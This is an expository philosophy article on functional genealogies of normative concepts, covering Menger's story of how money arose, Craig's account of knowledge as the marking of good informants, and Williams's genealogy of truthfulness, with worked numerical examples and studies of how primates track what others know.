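# Functional genealogies of normative concepts: whether knowledge, truthfulness and obligation answer needs that any social agents share

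## How a concept can be explained by the need it serves

A functional genealogy is a story about how people who lacked a certain concept would come to need it. Part or all of the story is knowingly invented. The aim is to find out what the concept does for the people who have it. Philosophers have told such stories mostly about normative concepts, which people use to guide and assess what they believe and do, such as knowledge, justice and obligation. These concepts are very abstract, and it is hard to say offhand what anybody would lose by not having them.

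Few philosophers have used this method, and several of them knew each other. David Hume explained property and promises in this way in the third volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Craig (1990) did the same for knowledge in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Bernard Williams for truthfulness in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), and Miranda Fricker for testimonial justice, the virtue of not letting prejudice decide whom one believes, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Pettit (2015) explained moral responsibility similarly in *The Birth of Ethics*, lectures that he expanded into a book in 2018. Queloz (2021) gives the fullest account of the method, which he calls pragmatic genealogy, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*. He also traces who influenced whom. Craig and Williams were colleagues at Cambridge for two decades. Craig built on a paper that Williams published in 1973, and Williams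 named Craig's book as an inspiration for his own. Williams helped to supervise Fricker's doctoral thesis, and she remembers him handing her his copy of Craig's book. Her own book develops the ideas of both.

### Two questions about a concept

Someone puzzled by knowledge will usually ask what knowledge is. Queloz calls a question of the form "What is X?" a Socratic Question. Philosophers have long tried to answer such questions by proposing definitions and testing them against cases, but they still do not agree on what knowledge, truth or justice are. Queloz suggests first asking what would lead beings with our needs to start thinking in terms of X at all, which he calls the Pragmatic Question. An answer, if there is one, may help with the Socratic Question, since knowing what a tool does is a good start on saying what it is.

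The fact that a concept lets people make true judgements does not explain why they have it. The philosopher Jane Heal, whom Queloz cites, points out that minds are finite and the world has far more features than anyone could keep track of. I could sort all objects by whether I first saw them on a Tuesday, and plenty of my judgements would be true, yet nobody has a word for such objects or misses one. A way of sorting things also has to be worth the trouble, so saying that some people know things is not enough to answer the Pragmatic Question of why we have the concept of knowledge.

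For this purpose Queloz treats a concept as a technique of thinking. A person who has the concept of a tiger can tell tigers from other things and draw conclusions about them, such as that they eat meat and that one should run from a loose one. Every concept links conditions for applying it to consequences of applying it. The Pragmatic Question is then why it would help anyone to pick out just these features of the world and draw just these conclusions from them.

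The question concerns a whole community's practice of using the concept, not how a child learns the word "know" from its parents. The parents already have the concept, and we want to explain why they have it. The need it serves may be one that nobody is aware of, especially when the concept directs people's attention to lofty things and away from practical ones.

### The state of nature as a model

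To find out what need a concept serves, the genealogist imagines a community that lacks it. Philosophers call this community a state of nature, a phrase borrowed from political theory, where Thomas Hobbes and John Locke imagined life without government in order to justify having one. In a functional genealogy, the state of nature works more like a scientist's simplified model. The genealogist need not believe that such a community existed, just as a physicist can ignore air resistance when first studying falling bodies without believing that there was once no air.

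The genealogist first describes some agents, says what they want and what they can do, and leaves out everything that does not matter to the problem. She then shows that such agents, in that situation, run into a difficulty, and looks for the simplest practice that would remove it. That practice is a prototype of the concept under study, usually much cruder than the real one. Next she puts back the complications she left out, one at a time, and works out how each would force the prototype to change. If the result is close to the concept people actually have, she has some reason to think she has found what the concept is for. The first guess about the need can be fairly arbitrary. Queloz holds that it is justified later, by how much of the real concept it explains.

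A genealogy must not have its agents use the concept before they acquire it. So Pettit does not let his imagined people found morality by signing a contract, because to think of a contract as binding, they would already need the moral concepts that the story is supposed to produce. Each change must come from motives that the agents have at that stage, and nobody needs to foresee where the changes lead.

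The order of events in a functional genealogy is easy to misread, because "later" primarily means "with more of the complications put back". Queloz compares two ways of explaining a car's shape to a stranger. One is to follow the car down the assembly line. The other is to show an animation that bends a plain block, first to meet the need to move about, then the need to see the road, then the need to stay warm and dry. No factory builds cars in that order, but the animation shows why the windscreen is there, which a film of the assembly line might never do.

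### A worked example: money

Pettit and Queloz both illustrate the method with money, following a line of thought that goes back to the economist Carl Menger. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), Menger was puzzled that people everywhere exchange useful goods for small metal discs that seem to have no use. The traditional explanation was that a law or a general agreement had made the discs into money. Menger objected that such an important decision, repeated in so many places, would have left some record, and he knew of none. He set out to show that money could have arisen without such a decision.

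Menger describes three traders in a society where people only barter and accept only goods they want to use. A needs what B has, B needs what C has, and C needs what A has. For example, A could be a saddler who needs grain, B a farmer who has grain and needs salt, and C a salt seller who needs a saddle. Together they own everything they want, but no two of them can trade, because in each pair one person has nothing that the other will take.

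Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 kinds of goods, and that each trader brings one kind and wants one other kind, at random. The chance that the next stranger has what the saddler wants is 1 in 100, and the chance that such a stranger also wants a saddle is 1 in 99. The saddler would therefore have to approach 9,900 people, on average, to make one exchange.

The solution starts from the fact that some goods are much easier than others to trade away at a decent price. Menger calls this ease their saleableness. It is higher when many people want the good and keep wanting it, and when the good is easy to divide, carry and store. Salt fits this description. Menger's examples of goods that are hard to trade are astronomical instruments, anatomical preparations and Sanskrit writings.

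The saddler can now trade his saddle to the salt seller for salt he does not need, then trade the salt to the farmer for grain, and all three get what they want. He can do this even when he does not know of any farmer who is short of salt, since he has good reason to expect that one will turn up. It matters for the argument that the exchange is worth his while whatever the other traders think of salt as a means of payment. He only needs to see that salt is easier to pass on than saddles, which requires no agreement with them.

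At first only a few sharp traders notice this. The rest see them doing well and copy them. Each trader who accepts salt in order to pass it on makes it easier for others to pass on, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to accept it. Eventually everybody takes salt and everybody knows that everybody does. In the invented market, the saddler now needs only two short searches, through about 100 strangers to find a buyer for the saddle and about 100 more to find a seller of grain. Once salt has this position, Menger argues, it differs from other goods in kind rather than degree. The holder of salt can have anything in the market at once, while the holder of surgical instruments has to wait or sell at a loss.

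The traders now need a new concept to distinguish what they pay with from what they pay for. Menger points out that ordinary language makes this distinction by contrasting "money" with "wares" and "purchase" with "exchange". In terms of the technique described above, the condition for applying the concept is that people here generally accept the commodity, and the consequence is that one can take it in payment without having any use for it. Pettit stresses that the institution and the concept become available together, so nobody had to think of money first and then set it up.

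The last stage puts complications back until the salt used in a barter market has developed into something recognisable as our money. Precious metals replace salt because they last longer and pack more value into less weight. Traders have to test each lump of metal, so states begin to stamp coins of guaranteed weight and purity. People then find it easier to pass on written promises to pay than the metal itself. Pettit goes on to add governments that accept such promises for taxes, banks reliable enough to issue them and central banks that control their supply. Eventually nobody can exchange the promises for metal any more, and they circulate only because others will take them.

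### What the example teaches if it never happened

There was probably never a society that lived by barter alone, as Queloz notes, citing the anthropologist David Graeber. He adds that money may have owed more to the state's need for a unit in which to collect taxes. Servet (2026) notes in *The Barter Myth and the Conceptual Foundations of Economic Modernity* that the standard complaint about the barter story is the lack of evidence for it. This complaint counts against Menger, who believed that he was describing how money arose. Pettit and Queloz claim only that something very like money would be almost bound to appear even in a pure barter society, which can be true whether or not such a society ever existed.

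Imagining an economy without money shows what money does now. Every economy with many goods and many strangers would have the saddler's problem if money disappeared. People who have grown up with money hardly notice that it solves this problem, because it does so all the time.

Queloz (2024), in *Précis*, points out that one can also change the model's settings and see when the need goes away. If the market shrinks to two neighbours who always want each other's produce, or if everyone can take what they like from a common store, the traders no longer have any reason to accept salt they do not want. So the need for money comes from private stocks of goods, differing wants and a shortage of suitable partners. A historical record of the first coins would not, on its own, separate these conditions from everything else happening at the time.

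Pettit adds a reason for imagining agents with so little social feeling. His own genealogy of ethics assumes adults who mostly pursue their own interests. He knows this is unfair to a species that raises children and lives in families, but he chooses it as the worst case. If even such people would develop ethical concepts, then real people, who start with more goodwill and more shared custom, would be even more likely to.

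This separates the method from conjectures about human evolution. An evolutionary psychologist who traces a moral feeling to life in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, makes a claim that an excavation could count against, whereas no excavation could count against the story of the saddler. Craig and Williams both insisted on this difference, and Hume called the state of nature "a mere philosophical fiction". McPherson and Plunkett (2023), in *Counterfactual genealogy and metaethics in Pettit's The Birth of Ethics*, use Pettit's own term, "counterfactual genealogy", for an account of how something much like ethical thought would develop in stated circumstances, whether or not it did develop that way. Such a story can still fail, because a step may not follow from the agents' motives or the resulting concept may be unlike ours. Philosophers also dispute how much an invented history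 could explain or justify even if it succeeded.

### Generic and local needs

Some needs in the money story are more general than others. A generic need follows from very general facts about agents and their situation. For example, anyone who depends on other people for some of what they use needs some way of getting it from them. A local need, such as a state's need for a standard coin in which to collect taxes, exists only under particular social or historical conditions. The difference is one of degree. The saddler's need for a means of payment lies somewhere in the middle, since it presupposes a market but not a particular historical period.

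Most writers in this tradition begin with the most generic needs they can find. Craig did so by choice and saw no reason in principle to exclude local needs, which are specific to particular societies. Queloz thinks a good genealogy should include both kinds. Someone who looks only at generic needs might conclude that human life requires every feature of a concept, when some features suit only one kind of society. The opposite error is to dismiss the whole concept as a product of its time and overlook a plain need it has always met. Even when the need behind a concept is local, the people who have that need may be unable to do without the concept.

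### The question of parochialism

Human concepts are the result of a long history that could have gone differently. A concept is parochial if only agents with a particular nature or history have any reason to use it. Are knowledge, truthfulness and obligation parochial, or do they serve needs that any agents would have if they had to cooperate? The question applies to people in very different societies and to non-human social agents, including artificial ones.

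A functional genealogy helps with this question because its assumptions about the agents are explicit. In the case of money, none of them concern human bodies or feelings, so any traders with private stocks, differing wants and trouble finding partners would have the saddler's problem. They might solve it without money, though. If one clerk knew what everyone had and wanted, he could arrange the three-way swap of saddle, salt and grain directly. The clerk would be a functional equivalent of money, a different device that meets the same need. A concept can therefore be parochial either because other agents lack the need it serves or because they meet that need by other means.

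Pettit argues that ethics is close to inescapable "for creatures like us". He assumes that such creatures can attend to things jointly with others, care about their own welfare and that of their kin, and cannot secure it without relying on one another. He also allows that desirability and responsibility may be like colours, real features of the world that show up only for beings with a certain kind of access to it. Almost any agents that live together would need to rely on one another, but not all of them would care about their kin. How much of a concept survives without an assumption of that sort has to be worked out case by case.

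## Knowledge: Craig on the need for good informants

Every language seems to have a word for "know". Queloz takes this as a sign that the concept answers a very general need. Craig wrote *Knowledge and the State of Nature* to find out what that need is. It was the first book to devote a whole functional genealogy to a single concept.

Craig took his cue from Bernard Williams's remark that philosophers tend to think about knowledge the way an examiner does. An examiner already has the answer and wants to find out whether the candidate has it too. Outside the classroom, an inquirer usually lacks the answer and is looking for someone who has it. Craig thinks the concept of knowledge belongs primarily to the inquirer's question, "Who knows whether the bridge is down?", rather than the examiner's, "Does she know that the bridge is down?"

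### The inquirer's problem

Craig's state of nature is a small community of people who talk mostly face to face, cooperate, and differ in skill. They need truths about their surroundings, since someone who is wrong about whether a bear went into the cave may be killed. They can discover many of these truths with their own senses, memory and reasoning, which Craig calls their on-board resources. But each person can observe only what happens nearby, so if only one of them was near the cave this morning, the others have to ask her.

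Some of the people an inquirer could ask will be wrong, and she cannot check their answers directly, because if she could, she would not need to ask. She has to rely on a detectable property that usually goes with being right, which Craig calls an indicator property. If she wants to know whether a tiger is coming, one such property is sitting at the top of a tree. More often, she needs several signs together, as when people judge who is a competent healer.

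So the inquirer needs to pick out good informants, people she can recognise and rely on for the truth about a given question. The simplest concept that would let her do so is now usually called proto-knowledge. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, list what it takes to be a proto-knower on some question:

- She is as likely to be right about it as the inquirer's present purposes require.
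- She is honest with the inquirer.
- She can get the inquirer to believe her answer.
- The inquirer can reach her here and now.
- The inquirer can understand her.
- The inquirer can detect that she is a good informant on this question.

(Why she would stay honest when a lie would pay is a problem that Williams took up later.)

Craig offers these conditions as a description of the typical case, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. An informant can be useful without meeting all of them, and she need not even believe what she says. A creationist schoolteacher who knows the syllabus can still pass on the theory of evolution. Craig leaves the list loose because freakish cases are rare and checking for them takes time, so an inquirer does better with a concept that tracks what usually goes with right answers than with one that tracks only what always does.

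Craig uses this account to explain why philosophers have had so much trouble defining knowledge. Some say that a person knows something only if the fact caused her belief, others that she must have used a reliable method, and others that she must be able to give reasons. Each of these is a good sign that someone is a good informant, so each theory is partly right. The theories go wrong when they treat one sign as the whole of knowledge, which leaves them open to counterexamples.

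Proto-knowledge still differs greatly from knowledge. It applies only to people who can inform the inquirer, it depends on what she happens to need, and she never applies it to herself. It also takes no account of luck. *Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a man who believes he has a house key in his pocket. That key fell out as soon as he put it in, but he has another in his other pocket, which he has forgotten about. He is right that he has a key, yet most people would not say he knows it. Craig thinks users of proto-knowledge would not be sophisticated enough to make this distinction.

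### How the concept becomes shared

Craig explains the remaining development from proto-knowledge to knowledge by objectivization, his term for the process by which a concept stops depending on one user's needs and abilities. He thinks concepts in general undergo it. The most primitive thinker imaginable, which Craig illustrates with a barnacle, only has to distinguish situations that meet its present need from those that do not. An animal that will be hungry again tomorrow does better if it can also recognise food that is no use to it now. If it lives among others who return favours, it gains even more by recognising what would be useful to them. As Queloz points out, even a freeloader has to understand other people's points of view to use their directions. Such creatures therefore have reason to think about what things are like, independently of what any one creature can do with them.

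Craig describes several changes to the concept of proto-knowledge. One is that people start to apply it to themselves. When someone calls out "Who can tell me whether the river is passable?", everyone in earshot has a reason to consider whether they have been down to the river today.

People also begin to recommend informants to one another, and this creates pressure to change the standard for a good informant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three travellers want to know whether a ford is safe. Anna wants to pick plums on the other side, Ben has a cart full of grain, and Clara would be carrying a small child. Ben would lose nine times as much from a wrong answer as he would gain from a right one, so he needs an informant who is right at least 90 per cent of the time. Clara could lose 99 times as much as she could gain, so she needs 99 per cent. Anna risks little, so 70 per cent is enough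 for her. The only informant is a shepherd, who is right 92 per cent of the time when he says that the ford is safe.

As long as each traveller has a private concept, they have nothing to disagree about. The shepherd is a proto-knower for Anna and Ben but not for Clara.

Now Anna recommends the shepherd to Ben. This turns out well only because the shepherd is right 92 per cent of the time and Ben requires 90. Anna requires only 70 per cent, so she would have used the same words to recommend a shepherd who was right 75 per cent of the time, and Ben would have been wrong to listen. If she recommends the actual shepherd to Clara, Clara runs an 8 in 100 risk of error when she can accept only 1 in 100.

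Anna can allow for this among friends, whose needs she knows, but not among strangers. Suppose that a stranger is equally likely to have needs like Anna's, Ben's or Clara's. If Anna's recommendation reaches ten strangers, the chance that at least one of them is like Clara is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98 per cent. To recommend an informant safely to everyone, she must therefore require 99 per cent reliability, even though she would settle for 70 herself. Craig explains the high standard in the same way. In a passage that MacBain (2004) quotes in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, he writes that we set it so that "we need not fear reproach if they follow our recommendation". The need to recommend informants to strangers also explains why luck starts to matter, since someone with a great deal at stake will not want an informant who was right by accident.

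By this standard the shepherd no longer counts as knowing, although he is as reliable as he ever was and would still be good enough for Anna and Ben. The philosopher Richard Feldman objected that such a standard is too high for everyday life. If a visitor asks where to get the best coffee, hardly anyone is *very* likely to be right, so there would be nobody to recommend. MacBain replies that people do want informants who are very likely to be right, and that a lack of them doesn't show the standard is too high. But this still leaves the visitor without a recommendation. It seems better to say that Anna can make weaker recommendations, such as telling people that the shepherd is usually right, and keep "he knows" for informants she would recommend to anyone.

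The standard can also rise only so far. Queloz argues that if nobody could meet it, the concept would not help any inquirer find an informant and would lose its point. Craig uses this part of his account to explain why people are ambivalent about scepticism, the view that nobody knows much. They can always imagine a more demanding inquirer, but they also need to be able to say that somebody knows.

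Some philosophers conclude from Craig's story that the standard for knowledge changes with the situation. Contextualists think that "knows" means something stronger in a courtroom than in a bar, so Anna could truly say that the shepherd knows and Clara could truly deny it. But if Clara hears that Anna said "he knows", she cannot use this information until she finds out what standard Anna had in mind. John MacFarlane suggests instead that people judge every claim to knowledge, including old ones, by the standard that matters to them now, so they do not have to remember the standard behind each claim. Kusch and McKenna think that a genealogy can explain why both views are attractive without deciding between them.

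Once recommendations are common, people begin to rely on them, so Clara can accept that someone knows about the ford even if a recommendation is the only sign she has. Jonathan Dancy objected that the recommender may be worse than Clara at spotting good informants. He suspected that being recognisable was never part of the concept of knowledge. Similarly, being recognisable is no part of being a doctor, even though we want a doctor we can recognise as one. MacBain answers that a recommendation certifies that the informant meets a high standard, but this assumes that the recommender can judge informants well, which Dancy doubts.

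Queloz offers a better way out, because he separates proto-knowledge from the concept we have now. An informant whom the inquirer cannot recognise is no use to her, so the first form of the concept has to include recognisability. The later form can do without it. Queloz takes an example from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had little formal training, and his peers found it hard to see how good he was, but he knew his mathematics all the same. (Miranda Fricker's work is about what happens when prejudice decides which signs people look for.)

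Finally, people who act in groups have a reason to keep track of who knows things even when nobody is going to be told anything. A hunting party needs someone who can find the spring, whether or not he can explain the way to the others. In Craig's example, Luigi knows where he buried Mario's body but won't tell anyone. Feldman thought that cases like this show that being a good informant is irrelevant to knowledge. But Luigi's accomplices and the police both have reason to care about what he knows, and a concept that applied only to willing informants would be of little use to them.

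### Why nothing simpler would last

Queloz thinks that there were probably never people who had only the concept of proto-knowledge. In a real community, the complications that Craig puts back one at a time would all be there from the start, because people who get information from each other also recommend informants, rely on recommendations and do things together.

If people had only the private concept, then when Anna called the shepherd a good informant, she would mean that he was good enough for her, today, given what she could detect. Ben could do little with this unless he asked what she wanted to find out, how much was at stake, and how she could tell that the shepherd was any good. He would have to ask these questions every time someone recommended an informant. People in this position would soon prefer a concept that let them pass on recommendations without having to answer them.

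So Queloz expects every human society, as far back as we can trace, to have had the concept of knowledge or something very like it. The concept's actual history would then begin at the last stage of Craig's story, and the earlier stages are meant to explain why we do not find a simpler concept anywhere.

This is a good argument that a purely private concept would not last, but it is less clear that only one shared concept could replace it. Kusch and McKenna allow that different communities might give different weight to the different steps. It also matters that people rarely have figures like the shepherd's 92 per cent. If Anna had one, she could pass it on and let Clara decide for herself, and there would be no need for a standard that suits everybody. Such a number would be a functional equivalent of at least part of the concept of knowledge.

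Craig also disagrees with Kusch and McKenna about how much of proto-knowledge survives. Craig thinks that the need for good informants is still the core of our concept. Kusch and McKenna agree that the situation he describes still comes up every day, but they doubt that this makes it the core. They point out that *Homo sapiens* developed out of *Homo erectus*, yet nobody thinks that *Homo erectus* is the essence of *Homo sapiens*. Kusch had already argued in *Knowledge and Certainties in the Epistemic State of Nature* (2011) that knowledge is a family-resemblance concept, Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a concept whose cases overlap in various ways without all having one thing in common.

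### Other jobs the concept might do

People have many purposes in saying that somebody knows something. Several philosophers think the main one is to signal that an inquiry can stop. Krista Lawlor thinks it is to give assurance, as when someone says "I know he'll be there" so that others can count on it. Others mention deciding who is to blame, or honouring a person for what she has found out.

Kusch and McKenna reply that an artefact can have more than one function, and that some of its functions explain its existence better than others. A screwdriver can stir a drink, but only because it has the shape it needs for turning screws. They call turning screws its designated function and stirring drinks an accidental one. An artefact may also have several designated functions. These can be equally important, as cutting and sawing are for a Swiss Army knife, or one can take priority, as holding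 beer does over being beautiful for a beer glass.

They accept that ending inquiry is too common a use of "knows" to be accidental. It is harder to say whether this use depends on picking out good informants or the other way round. Finding a good informant allows an inquirer to stop, but one could also say that we look for good informants because they allow us to stop. Kusch and McKenna offer a reason for preferring Craig's order. Everyone has to stop inquiring at some point but may not need a word for it, whereas pointing out an informant to other people requires some sort of public sign. Michael Williams, however, thinks that people in Craig's state of nature could get the information they need without any word for knowledge, and that the word becomes necessary only when there are institutions that hold people responsible for what they claim.

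Kusch and McKenna also say that nobody has worked out a rival to Craig's account in nearly as much detail. This counts in Craig's favour, but it doesn't rule out such a rival. They conclude that the concept of knowledge may well have several designated functions, none of which reduces to the others.

Mikkel Gerken raises a different objection, using ordinary remarks about knowledge that do not seem to point out an informant. In one example, two friends are discussing the history of science, and one says that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun. Both friends already know this, and neither is looking to Galileo for information. In another, Samson tells his wife Sally that there is coffee in the pot. Sally, who has told him many times that she hates coffee, answers, "I know that there is coffee in the pot."

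Kusch and McKenna suggest that the remark about Galileo means that he was a good informant for people at the time. They say that Sally is presenting herself as a good informant about the coffee, and that Samson is supposed to work out that she does not need an informant. This reading seems strained, and Craig does not need it, because his claim is about why people have the concept, and once they have it they can use it for other things. People also toss coins to decide who goes first, which is no objection to the view that coins exist to pay for things. Gerken's examples are a more serious problem for philosophers who try to infer the meaning of "knows" directly from its function.

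### Whether knowledge comes before the concept

Hilary Kornblith thinks that philosophers, including Craig, should study knowledge itself rather than the concept of knowledge, just as chemists study water rather than what ordinary people mean by the word. This is because he takes knowledge to be a natural kind, a category that figures in scientific explanations. Biologists explain how animals survive by citing true beliefs that the animals reliably form and act on. Animals have knowledge in this sense, although they do not point out good informants to each other.

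Kusch and McKenna answer Kornblith by appealing to Richard Boyd, from whom he takes his account of natural kinds. Boyd holds that natural kinds are relative to a science and its interests, so there can be more than one kind of knowledge. Sociologists, for example, study whatever a community collectively accepts as knowledge, and by Boyd's standards that is a natural kind too. But Kornblith and Craig may disagree less than it seems. Craig asks why people have a concept of knowledge, and this would still be a good question if Kornblith were right about what knowledge is. Similarly, we can ask why people wanted a word for gold, even though gold existed before the word did.

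Timothy Williamson objects to Craig's starting point, our need for true beliefs, and asks why that need should be more basic than the need for knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief, truth and some further ingredient. He thinks that knowledge is basic, and that we should understand belief in terms of it. Kusch and McKenna do not expect to settle the dispute, since whether the objection has any force depends on whether one already accepts Williamson's view.

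Queloz thinks that the two views can be reconciled. Craig could say that inquirers need truths, and leave open whether they need to believe them or to know them. Queloz adds an argument from Williams's book on Descartes. To believe something is already to take it to be true, so an inquirer cannot collect beliefs first and pick out the true ones later. She cannot get true beliefs just by wanting them, so she needs a method. No method can aim at beliefs that are true by accident, so she has to look for beliefs formed in a way that generally leads to truth. If such beliefs amount to knowledge, she was looking for knowledge all along. That condition is a substantive assumption, but someone who agrees with Williamson can accept it.

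Queloz even thinks that Craig's story supports Williamson. If the concept of knowledge has no parts, we cannot explain why it is useful by explaining why its parts are useful, so we need another explanation, and Craig offers one.

Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker) charges Craig with circularity. To tell someone something properly, you have to know it. To see or remember that the river is high, you have to know that it is high. People without the concept of knowledge would therefore lack the concepts of telling, seeing and remembering, and it is hard to imagine how they could look for informants. Steven Reynolds has replied on Craig's behalf that they could have substitutes, such as a concept like seeing that covers only how things look and does not imply knowledge.

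Queloz thinks it is enough that one *could* make such substitutions. A model can separate things that always occur together in reality. Craig's story would fail if it took for granted the need to spot people who know things, but he derives that need from other needs. This seems right, but if Elizabeth Fricker is correct about how these concepts are related, Craig has shown only what the concept of knowledge does for people who already have it, and not that people could go from lacking the concept to having it.

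### Monkeys that keep track of what others know

Psychological research on how people understand each other's minds bears on Craig's hypothesis. For decades, most psychologists in this field tested whether people can attribute beliefs, especially false ones. Phillips and colleagues argue that tracking what others know is more basic. Children can do it at an earlier age than they can attribute beliefs, and adults do it faster. Monkeys and apes seem to do it too, although according to Phillips and colleagues they do not attribute beliefs at all.

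Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean (2019) ran one of the experiments behind this claim. A monkey and a human experimenter watched a piece of fruit move into one of two containers. A screen then blocked the experimenter's view, but not the monkey's. In half the conditions, the fruit came out of the container and went back in; in the other half, the fruit stayed still while the container moved off it and back. Either way, everything ended up where the experimenter had last seen it. The researchers then measured how long the monkeys looked, on the usual assumption that monkeys look longer at things they did not expect.

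The monkeys expected the experimenter to reach for the fruit in the right place when only the container had moved, but not when the fruit itself had moved. She would have had a true belief about where the fruit was in both cases, so monkeys that attributed true beliefs should have expected the same thing each time. *Actual Knowledge*, the same team's reply to critics of *Knowledge before Belief*, concludes that the monkeys were tracking knowledge. Once the fruit had moved without her seeing it, the experimenter was right only by coincidence, like the man with the forgotten key.

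The team argues that this ability is mainly for learning from others. Suppose your flatmate has hidden the biscuits and you do not know where. Knowing that she knows does little to help you predict where she will go, but it does help you decide whom to ask or follow. The psychologists' view, which they reached from experimental evidence, is very close to Craig's account of the inquirer.

The evidence fits Craig's story only in part, though. Monkeys do not recommend informants to each other, so a creature can apparently keep track of what others know without any public way of marking it. That suits Craig's distinction between the private concept and the shared one. But he also thought that people would begin to discount lucky true beliefs only at a late stage, under pressure from very demanding inquirers. If monkeys already do something similar, he may have placed this feature too late in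 his story. The team also cites studies in which ordinary people were fairly willing to attribute knowledge in cases that philosophers had invented as examples of luck without knowledge. So the shared concept may exclude less luck than Craig supposed.

Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, agree that some way of tracking knowledge comes first, but think that what monkeys and young children have falls short of our concept. Suppose that Eve sees Clark Kent go into a house. She knows that Clark Kent is inside, but she does not know that Superman is inside unless she knows that they are the same man. Children begin to understand this at about four, the age at which they begin to understand false beliefs. On this view, younger children and monkeys track what someone has witnessed but not how she thinks of it. Rakoczy and Proft predict that adults will no longer judge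 knowledge faster than belief when a question depends on this difference.

The claim that primates do not attribute beliefs is also open to dispute. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, describes an experiment in which great apes passed a false-belief test designed for infants, which records where they look in anticipation. By contrast, the review *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex* covers studies that found no sign that macaques attribute false beliefs. Apes and monkeys may differ in this respect.

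Several commentators accepted much of the evidence but argued about how to explain it. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, agreed that people attribute knowledge faster but complained that the team had not explained why. The team answers in *Actual Knowledge* that you can track what others know with a single picture of the world, by noting which parts of it they are in touch with. To track beliefs, which may be false, you need a separate picture for each person. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, stressed that knowing is more than being right. She holds that knowledge is a state that can attach only to truths, and the team replies that monkeys are unlikely to have any idea of what could or could not be the case. Bender and Gatewood argued that culture and language also shape how people relate knowledge to belief. If so, even a concept with very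 old roots could differ from one society to another.

### What the agents have to be like

The derivation depends on a few facts about the agents, and one can see what each contributes by imagining agents without it.

Agents need good informants only if they have separate stores of information. Kusch and McKenna point out that omniscient creatures would have no use for good informants. Agents who all drew on one common memory would have no use for them either, even if they knew very little, because none of them could have an answer that the others lacked.

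Craig's agents must also depend on testimony. Agents with separate memories could do without informants if each could easily go and look for herself. If they could read each other's memories, they would need to judge whether a memory was accurate, but it would not matter whether its owner was honest, willing to talk or easy to understand. Craig also assumes that his agents cooperate, which Bernard Williams thought Craig should have explained.

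Finally, they must differ in their needs and abilities. If Anna, Ben and Clara all needed 90 per cent reliability and could all recognise the same signs, Anna could simply recommend the shepherd to either of the others. Her private concept would already suit everyone, so they would have no reason to raise the standard to 99 per cent.

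## Truthfulness: Williams on valuing honesty for its own sake

Craig counts honesty among the qualities an inquirer wants in a good informant, but he does not explain why informants would stay honest when lying would benefit them. Williams (2002) takes up this question in *Truth and Truthfulness*, arguing that people can rely on each other for the truth only if they value truthfulness for more than the good it does them.

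Williams wrote the book against thinkers he calls the deniers. He takes one of them, the philosopher Richard Rorty, to be saying that people should stop fussing about truth and aim directly at things like solidarity, democracy and less cruelty. Williams thinks the concept of truth is too basic to define, so he doesn't offer a definition in reply. He also thinks nobody can give the concept up, because everyone who has beliefs and a language already relies on it. But people can stop caring about finding out the truth and telling it, and he wants to show what they would lose.

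### Pooling what people know

Williams's state of nature is a small society whose members share a language but have no writing and no elaborate technology. As in Craig's story, each member can observe only what is nearby. Someone who was at the river this morning can tell the others that it has flooded just because she was there. Williams calls this a purely positional advantage, and everyone has it about some things but not others. If ten people watch ten different places and pool what they see, each learns about all ten while watching only one.

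Someone who contributes to the pool may be wrong, or may not say what she believes. Williams therefore distinguishes two virtues of truth, Accuracy and Sincerity, which he capitalizes because he uses the words in a slightly technical sense. Accuracy is the disposition to take care to get one's beliefs right, and Sincerity is the disposition to say what one believes.

Accuracy takes effort. A lookout who glimpses a brown shape at dusk can report a bear straight away, or she can go closer, which takes time and is risky. Williams points out that nobody faces the question "Shall I believe the truth?", because a person who sees that a belief is false has already stopped believing it. But the lookout has to decide how much trouble to take, and she may settle for the first idea that comes to mind, or for what she would like to be true.

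Williams does not think we must always tell the truth. A homicidal maniac who wants to know where someone is, for example, has no claim to be told. Sincerity also takes more than avoiding false statements. In his 2003 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn picks out the example of Saint Athanasius, who was rowing down a river when his persecutors asked him where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away." Williams sees no great moral difference between such an answer and a lie. Hearers always rely on more than literal meaning, so misleading truths can damage a pool of information as badly as lies do.

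### Why a lie can pay

A person who forms her beliefs carefully benefits herself, because she acts on them. Sincerity mostly benefits other people. In Williams's example, a hunter has found prey that he would rather keep for himself and his family. He gains when everybody else is honest but loses by being honest himself. Economists use the term "free rider" for someone who benefits from a shared practice without contributing to it.

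Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hunter gains 5 by telling the others that the valley is empty, but loses 20 if they find out that he lied, because they stop sharing with him. If p is the chance that they find out, his average gain from lying is 5 − 20p, which is positive whenever p is below 25 per cent. On average, he gains 3 if the chance is 10 per cent and loses 3 if it is 40 per cent.

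Now suppose that the community has ten people and that each lie leaves each of the other nine 1 worse off. If everybody lies once, at a 10 per cent chance of detection, each person gains 3 from her own lie and loses 9 from other people's, so she ends up 6 worse off than if everyone had been honest. She still does better by lying, because if she alone were honest she would end up 9 worse off.

Some moral philosophers have replied that every lie damages the practice of assertion, which the liar needs too. Williams is unconvinced, because nobody can say how many lies would destroy the practice, and it regularly survives a great many.

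Having a language guarantees honesty only about things the hearer can observe for herself, and people need informants for the things they cannot observe. Children learn to speak partly by hearing sentences in situations where those sentences are plainly true, so people who lied all the time could not teach their children to talk. But in those situations the speaker has no advantage to exploit. When a parent says "There's a dog", the child can see the dog as well as the parent can.

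### Why calculation is not enough

The difficulty remains even if people are better-natured than the hunter. Williams considers two people who would both rather cooperate than take advantage of each other. Suppose each gets 10 if both share what they know and 4 if both keep quiet. If only one shares, she gets 0 and the other gets 6. Neither wants to cheat a partner who shares, since 10 is more than 6. But if q is the chance that the other will share, sharing brings 10q on average, while keeping quiet brings 6q + 4(1 − q). Sharing is better only if q is above 50 per cent, so even people of good will need some assurance that the other will share.

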